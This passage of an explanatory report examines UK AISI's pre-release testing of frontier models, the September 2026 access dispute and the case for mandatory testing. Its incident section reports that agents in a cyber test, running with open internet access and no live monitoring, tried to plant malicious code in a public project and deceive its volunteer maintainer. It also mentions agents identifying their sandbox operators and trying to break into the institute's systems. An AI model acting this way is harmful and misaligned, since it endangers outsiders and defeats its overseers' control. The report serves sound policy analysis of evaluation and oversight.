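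The 2024 paper *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* explains part of the difficulty. When a model completes a dangerous task, it can do at least that much, but a failure may only mean that the tester did not draw out the model's full ability. An institute can therefore prove that a model is dangerous more easily than that it is safe, and a test that finds no danger is weak evidence that anyone avoided harm.

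### The July 2026 incident

In the best-documented case of an institute's testing affecting outsiders, agents in a UK AISI cyber test acted against real people and organisations on the internet. The institute's security staff noticed unusual data leaving its research systems on 28 July 2026. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive the volunteer who maintained it. The volunteer refused the code. UK AISI has found no evidence that the incident caused harm.

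The test covered seven models in 122 runs. Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of those runs.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The share of runs that went wrong, which the table suggests was 21% for Mythos 5 and 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, is a poor basis for comparing the models. Some agents found and reused material that an earlier agent had left online, so one bad run made others more likely.

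UK AISI's own choices contributed to the incident. It had given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, and developers' cyber filters were off so that the test would show the models' full ability. Both were common practice among evaluators. But nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the task appear to have no permitted solution. The behaviour began on 25 July and, because the test had no live monitoring, continued for up to three days until general security monitoring detected it.

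UK AISI had already published reasons to be careful. In April it reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes had identified the organisation running it and one of the operators. On 21 July, four days before the first unsanctioned action, it published its study of cheating in cyber tests, in which one model tried to get into the institute's own systems. UK AISI admits that it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. All its other evaluations already had finer network controls.

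UK AISI responded better than it had prepared. Staff ended every run within an hour of the alert, and the institute warned the affected parties and published a detailed account in August. It paused its riskiest tests and had resumed most of the work by October. On 1 October, it published an update on its security changes and the work remaining. The planned changes include live monitoring that can block an agent, a requirement to justify internet access for each test, and checks that every task can be solved in the intended way.

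UK AISI has said that discovering this behaviour "in a controlled evaluation" is exactly what it exists to do. The discovery was valuable because it showed developers and other testers that agents could behave this way without being told to. But the test was not well controlled, and an alert volunteer helped keep it from doing damage. UK AISI also investigated itself, with help from the two companies whose models were involved. It said it intended to have METR carry out an independent review, but UK AISI and METR were still discussing the scope when the account appeared.

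The incident weakens one argument for giving institutes more access. Critics of outside testing have mainly worried that evaluators might leak secrets, but a government tester can also do harm by running a powerful model with its protections off. As far as the published account shows, the developers who granted that access could not stop the test themselves.

### Seventeen days without full access

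In a second setback, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until American agencies had reviewed them, Politico reported on 24 September 2026. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. An American official explained that "they're American companies" and that the policy applied to every new frontier model. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story, adds that officials wanted American systems to be secure before partners received the models.

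The companies appear to have complied. Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026) reports that they did not object and that Anthropic restricted UK AISI's access to Claude Mythos 5.1. Kelly notes that this was the second time in a month Anthropic had not submitted a model.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) described this as a softer American stance on international safety work. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. The restriction may have lasted longer, since the request must have come before Politico heard of it.

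Some testing continued. On 28 September UK AISI published results showing that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The institute may have run those tests before the request.

The dispute offers a rare chance to see what happens when the institute doesn't test new models. OpenAI and Anthropic had launched new models on 22 September, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, and Kelly reports that UK AISI would not get to test them. If so, neither company treated a British test as a condition of release, and the institute had little influence over those releases. Its tests can still be useful, because a developer can learn from a test without delaying a release for it.

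Seventeen days is also a long time for this work, since a light round of testing followed by a standard one takes two to four weeks by UK AISI's figures. A seventeen-day delay could use up the whole period between a developer finishing a model and releasing it.

### Is voluntary testing enough?

Critics of the present system argue that an institute without legal powers can examine only what developers choose to show it, for as long as they allow. The September dispute and the published record on timing support this view. UK AISI called tight deadlines "a key challenge" in 2024, and it reported in 2026 that agents can solve harder tasks when testers give them more computing power. A rushed test with little computing power is therefore likely to understate what a model can do.

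Defenders reply that goodwill can get an institute access that a law might not. UK AISI received models with their cyber filters disabled because developers regarded it as a trusted partner. A company facing a legal demand might hand over only what the law required. The institute's early start also counts in its favour, since it was running pre-release tests years before the EU AI Office gained its enforcement powers.

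This reply explains why voluntary access has been productive, but it doesn't justify relying on voluntary access alone. A law could guarantee a minimum, such as a fixed number of weeks with each new model, and leave developers free to offer more. The harder problem for Britain is that such a law would bind American companies only if they wanted to do business there. They would also still face pressure from their own government, which stopped some British testing merely by asking.

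That request also makes it harder to call the testing voluntary. Constantin (2026) reported in July, in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A developer that depends on the government's goodwill may find it hard to refuse a test, or to let someone else run one, even if the law allows it.

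The formal American system remains optional. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a framework that invites developers to have their most advanced models tested for the ability to carry out cyberattacks. The White House completed it by its August deadline under the executive order of 2 June, weeks after AI agents had broken into real companies. The framework covers hacking and leaves other dangers, such as help with biological weapons, to separate arrangements.

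Earlier in the year, Cybersecurity Dive reported that the administration was also considering mandatory reviews of all new models. It added that nobody knew which standards US CAISI would apply in its voluntary tests, and that "trustworthy" and "secure" are hard to define. Developers can accept vague standards when the results are only advisory, but they would want to know the passing criteria in advance if a result could block a product worth billions.

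Critics also object that institutes can't act on what they find. UK AISI could warn ministers and the public about a dangerous model but could not stop its release. It argued in 2024 that the science was too young for it to certify models as safe, and the evidence on lower bounds supports that position. But a regulator doesn't need to certify safety to act on a proven danger. A power to delay a model that has helped testers build a working attack would rest on much firmer evidence than a power to approve models that passed their tests.

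Because institutes depend on developers for access, one that embarrasses a company may lose access to that company's next model. The public record doesn't show UK AISI treating any developer leniently, though outsiders can't see what it decided not to publish. It published unflattering results on GPT-6 Astra during the access dispute, and its incident report named Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

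Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude from the dispute that UK AISI should rely less on privileged access by supporting British testing companies, helping government departments set requirements for the AI they buy, and researching subjects such as how to identify and trace AI agents. This would make the institute harder to shut out, but it would also spread about a hundred technical staff over more work, a risk they acknowledge.

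UK AISI took a similar step on 12 October, the day after the Telegraph's report, when it published guidance on technical practice for frontier developers. Daws (2026), in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*, says the guidance addresses gaps that appear while developers train and evaluate their models. A test just before release comes too late to catch problems that arise earlier, such as when a company's own researchers start using an unfinished model as an agent. Developers can follow the guidance without giving the institute access to anything, but they can also ignore it. The guidance is less than two months old, and there is no good evidence yet on whether developers are following it.
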